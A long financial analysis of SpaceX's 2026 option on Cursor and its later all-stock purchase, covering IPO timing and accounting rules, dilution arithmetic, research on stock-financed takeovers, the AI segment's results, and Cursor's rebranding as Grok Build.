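The Next Web reported that SpaceX didn't buy Cursor immediately because the IPO was so close. The most likely obstacle was the prospectus. *There's No Time to Buy Cursor* (Levine, 2026), published the day after the announcement, explains that a prospectus traditionally includes several years of audited accounts. A large purchase just before an IPO can mean including the other company's audited accounts as well.

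Regulation S-X, which governs the accounts that companies file with the US regulator, covers businesses that a company has already bought and those it will probably buy. If the purchase hasn't closed, a prospectus needs the target's separate accounts only when the target is more than half the buyer's size on at least one of several tests. One test compares the purchase price with the buyer's market value. A company with no listed shares has no market value, so it has to use its total assets instead. By that test, SpaceX would have had to include Cursor's accounts unless it had more than $120 billion of assets.

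If SpaceX had agreed outright in April to buy Cursor, the purchase would have become probable, and SpaceX might have had to publish Cursor's accounts before the IPO. Preparing and auditing those accounts might have delayed the listing. The accounts would also have shown investors the negative gross margin that Cursor reportedly had over the winter. With an option, SpaceX could argue that it hadn't decided whether to buy Cursor, and in the prospectus it referred to the acquisition of Cursor, "if any". A listed company that completes a large purchase generally has about 75 days afterwards to file the acquired company's accounts.

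That argument had become a little less convincing by June. Bloomberg Law had reported in May that SpaceX expected to go ahead with the purchase, and Fortune (2026) called it highly likely because the cancellation fee was so large. Fortune also reported that SpaceX had added a warning to the prospectus that it "may issue a significant amount of equity" in future deals. Many observers took this as a hint about a merger with Tesla, but it was also consistent with the Cursor purchase.

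Buying Cursor earlier would have meant extra paperwork for SpaceX without bringing Cursor's revenue into its accounts before the listing. The purchase needed antitrust clearance and took 59 days from the merger agreement to closing. At that pace, an agreement signed on 19 April would have closed on 17 June, five days after SpaceX listed.

The form of payment was another reason to wait. Paying $60 billion in cash would have used about four-fifths of the IPO money, so SpaceX needed to pay in shares, which had no market price before the listing. The two sides would have had to agree on SpaceX's value just before investors set one. Fortune (2026) quoted Franco Granda, PitchBook's SpaceX analyst, as saying that the IPO had given the company "a valuation and a premium currency".

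Listing also made abandoning the deal less attractive. Before the IPO, SpaceX could have paid the exit fee in shares. Afterwards, it would have owed $10 billion in cash for leaving, while buying Cursor required only shares. Managers who wanted to conserve cash might have bought Cursor even if they had become less enthusiastic about it since April.

These reasons explain well why the purchase followed the listing, but not why SpaceX made any deal in April. The company could have avoided all of these problems by first approaching Cursor in late June.

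### Other reasons to sign in April

The best alternative explanation for the date is Cursor's $2 billion funding round, which Cursor abandoned when it made the deal with SpaceX. SpaceX's price was up to 20% higher than the investors' valuation of at least $50 billion, although Cursor's owners would receive nothing from the sale until SpaceX completed it. If the round had closed first, Cursor would have had new investors to satisfy, plenty of cash and less reason to give one company an exclusive right to buy it.

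Waiting could also have raised the price. Investors were valuing Cursor at $50 billion, about 25 times its February run-rate of $2 billion. Applying the same multiple in June gives $65 billion on the $2.6 billion of business revenue Cursor was reporting, or $100 billion on the higher estimate of $4 billion. Investors often pay lower multiples as companies grow, so these figures may be too high. But fixing the price at $60 billion was valuable to any buyer that expected Cursor to keep growing quickly, whether or not the buyer was planning an IPO.

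Cursor also needed computing power. Anthropic's lease with SpaceX covers about 325,000 chips for $15 billion a year, or roughly $46,000 per chip. At that price, the entire $2 billion funding round would have paid for about 43,000 chips for a year, with nothing left for salaries. This helps explain why Cursor might prefer a partner with data centres to another group of investors.

But the need for computing explains the partnership better than it explains the option. Anthropic rented SpaceX's chips without offering to sell itself. Cursor couldn't pay anything like Anthropic's rent, so it may have offered SpaceX the right to buy the company instead. In that case, the option was partly a way to pay for computing, and its date depended on when Cursor needed to train its next model.

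An IPO motive, the funding round and the need for chips would all lead to a deal in the spring, so the date alone can't distinguish between them. Other evidence could:

- When SpaceX and Cursor began talking. If SpaceX made its first approach after hearing about the round, the round probably set the date. An approach that grew out of planning for the IPO would point the other way.
- When the round was due to close. If investors were about to sign in late April, SpaceX had to act by then. If they still needed another two months, the hurry would need a different explanation.
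- What SpaceX told prospective investors at the briefings it had planned for April. Prominent use of Cursor would suggest that managers valued the deal for the IPO, especially if they had asked for it to be ready in time.
- Whether SpaceX had considered buying a coding company before it decided to list. If it had, the IPO may have affected the terms more than the decision.

SpaceX's decision to publicise the deal suggests an IPO motive more strongly than the signing date does. As a private company, it generally had no duty to announce an option on another private company, and it could have left the news for the public prospectus on 20 May. Instead, it posted the news two days after Cursor granted the option, while it was preparing to meet investors. But Cursor had to tell the investors whose round it was abandoning, and the news would probably have leaked within days, so SpaceX may simply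 have wanted to announce it first.

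## The arithmetic of paying with SpaceX shares

SpaceX's existing owners gave up about 3% of their company for Cursor, or roughly 3.5% counting awards that Cursor's staff have yet to earn. SpaceX didn't necessarily get a bargain, even though the price looked low next to its own valuation. Research on IPOs explains well why a company would list before making a purchase like this one, but gives much less support to the idea that SpaceX arranged the purchase to help its listing.

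### Why list first and buy second

Before the listing, SpaceX's shares had no market price for Cursor's owners to check. That mattered less when SpaceX bought xAI with shares in February, because Musk controlled both companies. A listing also lets independent owners, such as Cursor's founders and investors, sell the shares they receive after any agreed waiting period.

Brau and Fawcett (2006), in *Initial Public Offerings*, surveyed 336 finance chiefs at companies that had listed, had withdrawn a planned listing, or were large enough to list but hadn't tried. They rated creating public shares for future acquisitions as the top motive for listing, and about three in five considered it important. Establishing a market price for the company came second, at about half.

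Executives may prefer to say they are listing to make acquisitions rather than to sell their own shares, so it helps to look at what companies do after listing. Celikyurt, Sevilir and Shivdasani (2010), in *Going Public to Acquire?*, followed nearly 1,300 US companies that listed between 1985 and 2004. Around three-quarters made at least one acquisition within five years, and they bought more than established companies in the same industries did. They paid with cash from the IPO as well as shares.

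Buying a company after an IPO is ordinary, though SpaceX did it unusually quickly. These studies are about how IPOs make acquisitions easier. Neither study tested whether an acquisition can make an IPO easier, which the IPO explanation of the April deal assumes.

Reports differ on how much cash the IPO raised because they count different things. SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026) offered 555,555,555 shares at $135, for a total of $75 billion. In August, SpaceX (2026) told analysts that it had raised about $85.7 billion after costs. The banks probably used their customary right to buy up to 15% more shares, which would raise the total to $86.25 billion and leave about $0.55 billion for fees. Even with the larger sum, SpaceX had good reason to save its cash and pay for Cursor in shares, since it spent $18.4 billion on equipment and buildings in the second quarter.

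### SpaceX's multiple and Cursor's

SpaceX listed at a value of $1.78 trillion (Granda, 2026, *SpaceX Update*). Five days later it was worth $2.64 trillion (Nusca, 2026, *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion*). The table compares those values and Cursor's price with revenue, in billions of dollars. The $3 billion row uses a midpoint between Cursor's February and June run-rates.

| | Value | Revenue | Multiple |
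|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, February run-rate | 60 | 2 | 30 |
| Cursor, midpoint | 60 | 3 | 20 |
| Cursor, June run-rate | 60 | 4 | 15 |
| Cursor, estimated 2025 revenue | 60 | 0.6 | 100 |
| SpaceX at listing, 2025 revenue | 1,780 | 18.7 | 95 |
| SpaceX on 17 June, 2025 revenue | 2,640 | 18.7 | 141 |

In April, PitchBook calculated that a rumoured $2 trillion valuation would put SpaceX at 125 times revenue. It used its own estimate of $16 billion in 2025 revenue, made before SpaceX published accounts that included X and xAI.

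Most people who called Cursor cheap compared its price as a multiple of run-rate revenue with SpaceX's as a multiple of the previous year's revenue, which is a little unfair. On 2025 revenue for both, Cursor was slightly more expensive than SpaceX. Switching from 2025 revenue to run-rate lowers Cursor's multiple from 100 to 15 but barely changes SpaceX's, because SpaceX's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was about $4.7 billion, or $18.8 billion annualised.

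The run-rate is still the better guide to Cursor, since a buyer in June was getting a business with revenue several times its 2025 average. Investors were looking at SpaceX's future revenue too. Granda forecast revenue of $37.5 billion for 2026, mostly because of the new compute leases, and on that forecast SpaceX listed at about 48 times revenue.

### Buying revenue at a lower multiple

If investors pay 95 times revenue for SpaceX, and SpaceX can buy Cursor's revenue at 15 times, it seems that SpaceX should gain from the purchase. The argument goes like this:

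1. SpaceX has about 13.2 billion shares at $135, for a total of $1.78 trillion.
2. It issues 444 million new shares, worth $60 billion, and receives a business with $4 billion of annualised revenue.
3. Investors apply SpaceX's multiple of 95 to that $4 billion and value it at $380 billion.
4. The whole company is now worth $2.16 trillion. Divided among 13.6 billion shares, that is about $158 each.

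On paper SpaceX's owners have gained 17%, although nothing about either business has changed. Everything depends on the third step, as the table shows.

| How investors value Cursor inside SpaceX | Value of Cursor | SpaceX share price |
|---|---|---|
| At SpaceX's multiple | $380 billion | $158 |
| At the price SpaceX paid | $60 billion | $135 |
| At half that price, because they doubt its growth | $30 billion | $133 |
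| As worthless | $0 | $131 |

Investors have little reason to value Cursor at SpaceX's revenue multiple. They pay a lot for SpaceX's revenue largely because of Starlink. Granda put Starlink's EBITDA margin at 63%, while Cursor had only recently begun to make a gross profit. A dollar of Cursor's revenue should be worth much less than a dollar of Starlink's, unless Cursor's growth or margins become much higher.

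Professional analysts also tend to value a company like SpaceX in parts. Granda compared each division with listed companies in the same business and kept PitchBook's April figure of $1.5 trillion for rockets and satellites. He attributed the remaining $1 trillion or so of SpaceX's mid-June value to AI, and thought that portion depended on renting chips to Anthropic and Google rather than on xAI building better models than its rivals. An analyst using this method would value Cursor at a coding company's multiple.

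Some investors are less careful, and Granda expected individuals, who received about 30% of the IPO shares, to trade on sentiment. So the purchase might have raised the share price for a while. But such a gain lasts only until investors look at Cursor separately, and SpaceX reports enough about its AI business for them to do so.

### How much of SpaceX changed hands

Issuing new shares dilutes existing owners, meaning each holds a smaller fraction of the company. Someone with 10 of a company's 100 shares owns 10%. If the company issues 3 more shares to buy a business, their stake falls to 9.7%. They are no poorer if the business is worth as much as the 3 shares.

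The dilution from a $60 billion purchase depends on what SpaceX is worth:

- At the $1.25 trillion valuation from the xAI merger, $60 billion is 4.8% of SpaceX.
- At its listing value of $1.78 trillion, it is 3.4%.
- At $2.64 trillion, it is 2.3%.

SpaceX's rising share price reduced the percentage of the company needed to buy Cursor, but it didn't reduce the price, since 2.3% of a $2.64 trillion company is still worth $60 billion. In June, writers treated the smaller percentage as a saving. Stan (2026), in *SpaceX's soaring stock makes acquisitions cheaper*, argued that the rising share price let SpaceX buy companies with less dilution. Ehsan (2026), in *SpaceX's Market Cap Surge*, wrote that the rise made Cursor look "nearly free". SpaceX's value had gone up by about 14 times the price of Cursor, but its owners would have had that gain without buying anything.

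The saving also disappeared before SpaceX issued the shares. SpaceX had promised Cursor's owners $60 billion worth of stock, not a fixed number of shares. As Nordqvist (2026), in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*, explains, the number depended on SpaceX's average price over the seven trading days before the purchase closed. The calculation had two steps:

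1. Divide $60 billion by the number of Anysphere shares, including those that staff could receive through awards and options. This gives the value of one Anysphere share.
2. Divide that value by SpaceX's average share price. The answer was 9.7142, so each Anysphere share became 9.7142 SpaceX shares.

If SpaceX's average price was $135, for instance, an Anysphere share was worth about $1,311. At an average of $200, that $1,311 would have converted into only 6.6 SpaceX shares.

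SpaceX allotted about 391 million shares for Cursor's stock and vested staff awards. It also replaced Cursor's other staff awards with its own, covering 29.1 million unvested stock units and 44.4 million options, for a total of up to 465 million shares. At the 16 June closing price, $60 billion would have equaled about 297 million shares. The 391 million figure is consistent with SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), which lists 13.58 billion shares in mid-October, about 400 million more than in late July.

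So SpaceX's shareholders bore the cost of the fall in its share price between June and August, while Cursor's owners were protected until closing. After that, both groups held the same shares and so took the same risk.

### Paying with overpriced shares

The low percentage would be a real saving if SpaceX's shares were overpriced. In the takeover model from Shleifer and Vishny's *Stock Market Driven Acquisitions* (2003), the market misprices companies and managers know it, so managers of overpriced companies use their shares to buy businesses that are less overpriced.

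Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 but are really worth $50. It buys a business worth $700 with 10 new shares, which have a market value of $1,000. The seller seems to receive a premium of $300, but the buyer has given up only about $500 of real value, so its long-term owners gain. The seller gains only if it sells the shares before the price falls. Shleifer and Vishny suggest that the target's managers may accept because they plan to sell soon or because the buyer rewards them personally.

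Later research is divided. In *Do Stock Mergers Create Value for Acquirers?*, Savor and Lu (2009) compared companies that completed share-paid takeovers with companies whose share-paid bids failed for reasons unrelated to the bidder's value. The failed bidders' shares did worse afterwards, which suggests that the successful bidders had gained by paying with overpriced stock. They found no such difference for cash bids. In *Are Stock-Financed Takeovers Opportunistic?*, Eckbo, Makaew and Thorburn (2018) reasoned that buyers with overpriced shares would use less stock when the seller knew them well, because such sellers are harder to mislead. They found that buyers used more stock with well-informed sellers.

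Cursor was fairly well informed because it had worked with SpaceX since April and could read the prospectus. But a seller that knows the shares are overpriced may still accept them if it can resell them quickly enough.

When SpaceX decided to buy Cursor, Morningstar estimated SpaceX's fair value at $62 a share, less than a third of the market price. At $62, the 297 million shares would have been worth only $18 billion. Morningstar judged the deal roughly neutral for SpaceX's owners, even though by its estimate SpaceX was buying Cursor with overpriced shares. It cut its fair value estimate from $63 to $62 but raised its best case from $154 to $169.

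If Morningstar assumed about that many new shares, it must have thought Cursor was worth less than $20 billion to SpaceX. The estimate is crude, because Morningstar rounds to the nearest dollar and a difference of one dollar a share amounts to $13 billion across the company. Even so, it shows how a buyer can pay with overpriced shares and still gain nothing if the target is also overpriced. AI investors had set Cursor's valuation in a very enthusiastic market.

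This theory gives the IPO reading a more interesting motive than publicity. Managers who expected investors to overpay for SpaceX had a reason in April to fix Cursor's price in dollars and pay later in shares. But if they expected the share price to fall soon after listing, they should have wanted to fix the number of shares at the June price. Under the formula they used, SpaceX's owners bore the risk of a fall for two months. If the April agreement had already settled the formula, the managers may have had no choice by June, but the terms don't look designed to unload overpriced stock.

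### Why the accounts show $42.5 billion

Ehsan reports that SpaceX recorded a purchase price of $42.5 billion and another $23.4 billion of equity awards for employees' future service. US accounting rules count shares toward the purchase price when they pay for what the sellers already own. Shares that employees would lose by leaving count as pay, and SpaceX records the expense as employees earn the shares. The lower purchase price therefore doesn't mean that SpaceX got a discount.

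The replacement awards make up less than half of the $23.4 billion, because 73.5 million stock units and options would have been worth at most about $10.5 billion. The rest probably includes shares that founders and staff received at closing but would forfeit if they left. That would also explain the low purchase price, since 391 million shares at $135 come to $52.8 billion.

The two accounting figures total $65.9 billion rather than $60 billion. Part of the difference may come from the accounting rules, which use the share price on the day the deal closes instead of a seven-day average. The rules also value an option at more than its holder would make by exercising it immediately, because the shares might rise later.

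The split affects SpaceX's future profits. If staff earn the $23.4 billion evenly over four years, a common period for such awards, SpaceX will record almost $6 billion of extra expense a year, more than Cursor's annual revenue run-rate in June. The awards use no cash, but they dilute existing shareholders just as other new shares do. Dividing only the $42.5 billion by Cursor's revenue, which gives a multiple of about 11, therefore understates the price SpaceX paid.

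SpaceX also expected to record most of the purchase price as goodwill, the amount a buyer pays above the value of the assets it can identify. Cursor had $3.1 billion of assets at the end of January, mostly cash, and $550 million of liabilities. If Cursor does badly, SpaceX may have to write off some of the goodwill as a loss.

### What the share price can show

| Date | Event | SpaceX share price |
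|---|---|---|
| 21 April | Option announced | No public price |
| 12 June | Listing | $135 offer price |
| 15 June | Second day of trading | $192.50 at the close |
| 16 June | Merger agreement | $201.80 at the close |
| 4 August | First results since listing | $125.33 at the close |
| 14 August | Purchase closes | Roughly $129 to $143, average of the previous seven trading days |
| 30 November | Cursor renamed | $137.92 at the close |

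The 16 June price comes from Tech Jack Solutions, a small technology site, and is consistent with Nusca's report of a price above $200 the next morning. The range for 14 August is an estimate from the deal's terms. The low end is $60 billion divided by 465 million shares, and the high end is $60 billion divided by 420 million, which leaves out the options. Between listing and 4 August, the shares traded between $107.01 and $225.64, according to 凤凰网's *SpaceX发布上市后首份财报* (2026), a Chinese report on the results.

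Economists usually measure investors' view of a takeover by the change in the buyer's share price when the news comes out, minus the change expected from the wider market. This works if the news is a surprise and the deal is large compared with the buyer's ordinary price movements. SpaceX was not yet listed in April, so there was no share-price change to measure. By the time it listed, investors had known about the option for seven weeks, and the $135 offer price already reflected their opinion of Cursor along with everything else about the company.

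The merger agreement on 16 June was hardly a surprise either, and it came on only the third day of trading. The shares rose 4.8% that day, adding about $122 billion to SpaceX's value. The rise was far more likely due to the price still settling after the IPO than to Cursor alone, since investors would have had to value Cursor at three times what SpaceX was paying. Only 4.2% of the shares were available to trade at first, so a modest amount of buying could move the value of the whole company.

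By August other news was moving the shares. Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* attributed weeks of weakness partly to fears of an AI bubble. On 4 August the price rose 9.4% before SpaceX published its results, then fell more than 8% in late trading as investors reacted to its spending on AI. International Business Times' *SpaceX Stock Surges After Share Unlock Puts Investors to the Test* (2026) reported that the price recovered to near $135 by 7 August, even though many early shareholders had just become free to sell. Musk had said that week that the Cursor purchase had almost cleared its regulatory checks, so investors learned little from the closing on 14 August.

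Cursor is also too small to stand out in SpaceX's share price. If SpaceX overpaid by $20 billion, a third of the purchase price, the loss would be about $1.50 a share, one-seventh of the shares' rise on 4 August.

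## What happened after SpaceX bought Cursor

In the third quarter of 2026, the first that included Cursor, SpaceX's AI segment nearly tripled its revenue and made an operating profit. Most of the new revenue came from renting computers to other AI companies, above all Anthropic. Cursor brought in about 8% of the segment's revenue. There is little sign so far that Grok has caught up with its main competitors.

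### The AI segment's results

The figures below are in billions of dollars. Those for the first two quarters come from the release SpaceX published with its August results (SpaceX, 2026). The third-quarter revenue comes from *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). SpaceX now calls the segment "Super Intelligence" (Gerut, 2026).

| | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep |
|---|---|---|---|
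| Revenue | 0.82 | 2.56 | 7.56 |
| Operating costs | 3.29 | 3.82 | 7.13 |
| Operating profit or loss | −2.47 | −1.26 | +0.43 |
| Capital spending | 7.72 | 15.83 | 16.44 |

The AI segment overtook Starlink's division in revenue but was still far less profitable. Starlink's division earned $2.37 billion in operating profit on $5.25 billion in revenue, a margin of 45%, compared with about 6% for the AI segment.

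The AI segment's costs rose much faster in the third quarter than in the second. In the second quarter, its revenue grew by $1.74 billion and its costs by $0.53 billion, or 30 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. In the third quarter, costs rose by 66 cents per extra dollar. One likely reason costs rose less in the second quarter is that SpaceX was renting out chips it already had. Research spending fell by $201 million that quarter while the direct costs of serving customers rose by $650 million, as one would expect if SpaceX moved some chips from training Grok to serving customers. By the third quarter, it was also paying for newly installed chips and for Cursor.

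Despite its operating profit, the segment was spending more cash than it brought in. Its capital spending was more than twice its revenue in the third quarter, and over the first nine months of the year it totaled about $40 billion, compared with $10.9 billion in revenue. SpaceX will record most of that spending as depreciation in later years, so the segment will need a lot more revenue to stay profitable.

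SpaceX also said that the AI segment had adjusted EBITDA of $1.1 billion in the second quarter. This measure of profit leaves out costs such as depreciation and share-based pay. It is flattering for a company that rents out chips, because the falling value of the chips is one of its main costs. The segment's depreciation and amortisation came to $1.9 billion that quarter.

SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told analysts in October that company-wide capital spending would rise from $19.6 billion in the third quarter to between $35 billion and $40 billion in the fourth, according to *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026). That would bring the year's total to between $83 billion and $88 billion. Analysts had expected about $70 billion, according to figures cited by Gerut.

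### Where the growth came from

SpaceX attributed $1.6 billion of its $1.74 billion revenue increase in the second quarter to its compute leases. One buyer, which SpaceX's filing calls only "Customer B", supplied about $1.5 billion, or 19.5% of the company's revenue. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* suggests the buyer was Anthropic, which fits the timing and size of Anthropic's lease.

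The rest of the segment grew much more slowly. Advertising revenue rose $24 million from the first quarter, and combined revenue from subscriptions, data licensing and developers' payments for Grok rose roughly $120 million. The $120 million estimate comes from subtracting a rounded figure, so it could be off by $50 million either way.

The third-quarter increase of $5.0 billion is harder to divide up, but a rough estimate is possible:

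| Source of the increase | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Cursor, from 14 August | 0.61 |
| Anthropic, if its rent rose to the full $3.75 billion a quarter | 2.23 |
| Advertising, subscriptions and the rest, if they grew as in the second quarter | 0.14 |
| Remainder, probably other leases | 2.02 |

On this estimate, leases account for about 85% of the growth. The rest may come partly from Anthropic renting more than it first agreed to, and from other tenants. *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, a Reuters report published by KSL, names Google and Reflection AI, another AI model developer, as tenants. It describes SpaceX's AI operation as "closer to a cloud provider's than an AI lab's".

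Google's lease should add more revenue in the fourth quarter. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month, or $2.76 billion a quarter, from October 2026 to June 2029. According to *SpaceX postQ*, an S&P Global research note (Patra and Kapadia, 2026), SpaceX's managers said in August that they expected cloud services to lead the AI segment's near-term growth.

Less than a fifth of this possible rent was guaranteed as of August. Anthropic and Google will pay SpaceX roughly $75 billion if both rent until 2029, but SpaceX put the contracted sales from all its new leases at $14.1 billion, because it counts only the period in which neither side can cancel. Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice, and if it does, SpaceX will still own the chips for years.

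In May, some commentators argued that SpaceX's future in AI lay in its data centres, and so far that is where the money has come from. Any who expected SpaceX to give up on selling its own AI were wrong, because it bought Cursor a month later.

### Earning from Claude Code and competing with it

SpaceX now earns money from business coding by selling Cursor to programmers and by renting chips to Anthropic, whose coding agent took many of Cursor's users. Over a full quarter, Cursor would have brought in about $1.2 billion, compared with $3.75 billion from Anthropic's lease at the full fee.

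Only part of that rent comes from coding, because Anthropic also sells other things and uses chips for research. But if half of the work on SpaceX's chips were coding, SpaceX would earn about $1.9 billion a quarter from Anthropic's coding business, still well above what it gets from Cursor.

SpaceX's chip lease to Anthropic only partly hedges against programmers choosing Claude Code over Cursor, because Anthropic pays a fixed monthly fee. When a programmer switches, SpaceX loses a subscription and collects no extra rent until Anthropic needs more chips. The lease also helps Anthropic serve the customers that Cursor is trying to win.

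The arrangement is expensive for Anthropic. Because the contract has a 90-day notice period, the rent may well be a large part of the $5.0 billion in short-term computing costs that Anthropic blamed for its third-quarter loss. If so, the contract contributed to both the profit in SpaceX's AI segment and Anthropic's loss, and Anthropic has a strong incentive to find cheaper capacity elsewhere.

### What Cursor added

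Cursor reportedly brought in $608 million between 14 August, when SpaceX took control, and 30 September. That is 8% of the AI segment's revenue for the quarter and about 4% of SpaceX's total. The period is 48 days long, so the annual rate works out as follows:

1. $608 million divided by 48 is about $12.7 million a day.
2. Multiplied by 365, that comes to about $4.6 billion a year.

At that rate, SpaceX paid about 13 times Cursor's annualised revenue.

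The $4.6 billion figure is better than the run-rates from the spring because it covers actual revenue after the purchase. But seven weeks is a short period, and Cursor charges business customers partly by usage, so a few very large bills or a quiet August could move the result. The figure is also an average, so if Cursor was growing, its run-rate at the end of September was higher.

Cursor's growth seems to have slowed, though this is uncertain. If Forbes was right, its run-rate doubled to $4 billion in the four months to June. It then rose only about 16%, to $4.6 billion, in the roughly three months to early September. Had it kept doubling every four months, it would have been close to $7 billion. But if the June figure was too high, or counted some revenue differently, the slowdown was milder. The September figure is 78% higher than the $2.6 billion of business revenue that Cursor itself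 was reporting in June, though it also includes individual customers.

Cursor's revenue doesn't show whether it made money. Buying Cursor very likely reduced the AI segment's reported profit, because of the $23.4 billion of share awards for Cursor's staff. If they earn the awards evenly over four years, the expense for 48 days is about $770 million, more than Cursor's revenue in that time, so the purchase probably can't explain the segment's move into profit. The awards use no cash, so the expense isn't evidence that Cursor was losing money on its customers.

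SpaceX has nonetheless emphasized Cursor to investors. Fortune (2026) reported that Johnsen told analysts in August that SpaceX could reach a $100 billion revenue run-rate by December, thanks to the cloud contracts and the pending purchase of Cursor. Cursor's $4.6 billion is less than 5% of that company-wide target, while the Anthropic and Google leases together come to about $26 billion a year. SpaceX averaged $4.9 billion of revenue a month in the third quarter and would need $8.3 billion in December to hit the target.

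In the August release, SpaceX also gave a plainer reason for the purchase than it had in the prospectus, writing that it was buying Cursor "to accelerate the AI enterprise opportunity". This is good evidence that SpaceX was moving into business software. It is weaker evidence of what its managers were thinking in April, because by August they had shareholders who wanted to know what the $60 billion was for.

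### The model SpaceX trained with Cursor

SpaceX released Grok 4.5 in July, less than three months after it announced the option. It called Grok 4.5 its largest and smartest model, "built to excel at coding, agentic tasks, and knowledge work", and said it had trained the model alongside Cursor. Grok 4.5 is based on the V9 foundation model, which has 1.5 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

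SpaceX didn't explain in the release what Cursor had contributed. Developers usually first train a foundation model like this on large amounts of text and code, then improve it by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Cursor's records of real coding sessions would be most useful in the second stage, and Cursor probably had little to do with the first because the time between April and July was so short.

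Grok 4.5 was the first Grok model trained with Cursor, but it was also bigger than earlier ones, so it is difficult to judge how much Cursor helped. A bigger model would probably have been better at coding anyway. A fair test would compare two versions of the same foundation model, one trained with Cursor's data and one without it.

Even if Cursor's help made a large difference, SpaceX got it before owning the company, since the two trained Grok 4.5 under the April partnership and the purchase closed in August. The model therefore supports the case for working with Cursor, which SpaceX could have continued to do for a while without using its option. It doesn't show that owning Cursor was worth another $50 billion. To justify that, ownership would have to give SpaceX something a partner couldn't, such as control over which model programmers see first or a claim on all of Cursor's future profits.

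Musk predicted in March that xAI would catch up with its competitors in coding and pass them by the middle of the year, but that doesn't seem to have happened. Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* reported in August that many people considered SpaceX fourth in the AI race, behind Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In October, the Reuters report in KSL still described Grok as overshadowed by the same three companies. These are journalists' judgements of Grok's overall standing, not coding tests, and a model can improve a good deal before its reputation does. But reputation matters almost as much as ability in getting programmers to use SpaceX's models, which was part of the reason it bought Cursor.

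### OpenAI's deadline

Cursor soon lost some goodwill among its suppliers because of the purchase. OpenAI planned to withdraw its models from Cursor on 12 November, exactly 90 days after SpaceX closed the purchase, so a notice period in OpenAI's contract with Cursor may have determined the date. OpenAI let the deadline pass without setting a new one, so businesses are unsure whether to plan around its models.

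OpenAI has reasons both to cut off Cursor and to keep supplying it with models. Cutting it off would hurt a competitor and might send some programmers to Codex. But OpenAI earns money each time a Cursor user picks one of its models, and some of those users would switch to Claude if OpenAI's models were no longer available.

For SpaceX, a cut-off would threaten revenue more than profit. Suppose a group of business customers uses only OpenAI's models and pays Cursor $100. Cursor spends $72 on OpenAI's fees and $8 on hosting and support, leaving a gross profit of $20. If Composer can do the same work for 30% of the cost, as in the earlier example, Cursor makes a gross profit of $70.40 on every $100 from customers who switch to Composer. Cursor could then lose more than two-thirds of these customers and still make as much gross profit as before.

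The actual result would probably be worse. Some customers would want a discount for accepting a model they hadn't chosen. Many use several companies' models, so they might respond to a cut-off by moving all of their work elsewhere. If customers left, SpaceX would also lose an audience for Grok and a source of training data.

Anthropic has more to lose than OpenAI from a quarrel with SpaceX because it rents chips from SpaceX. It cut off Windsurf's access to Claude over OpenAI's bid for the company, but it wasn't renting chips from OpenAI. If it cut off Cursor, SpaceX could give notice on the chip lease. SpaceX would lose a great deal of rent, so ending the lease would hurt both companies.

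### The new name and the customers

SpaceX renamed Cursor "Grok Build" on 30 November but kept its technology and choice of models. The change replaced a brand that programmers had been paying for with the name of Grok, the most disliked model in one developer survey that year.

There is a sensible case for the change. A programmer who opens Grok Build every day is more likely to try Grok, and a sales force can explain a single name to companies more easily. But customers may take the name as a sign that SpaceX will eventually favour its own model. SpaceX eases that worry for now by keeping the other models, but it can offer them only as long as their makers agree to supply them.

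Cursor's customers hadn't left in large numbers by the end of September. The $608 million is hard to reconcile with a mass departure, and in Ramp's records Cursor's share of large companies buying AI coding tools rose slightly between April and August. But both pieces of evidence predate OpenAI's deadline and the change of name to Grok Build. Companies also tend to stay until their contracts run out, even when their programmers have already switched to another tool. SpaceX's fourth-quarter results will be the first to cover Cursor for a full three months, but will include only one month under the new name.
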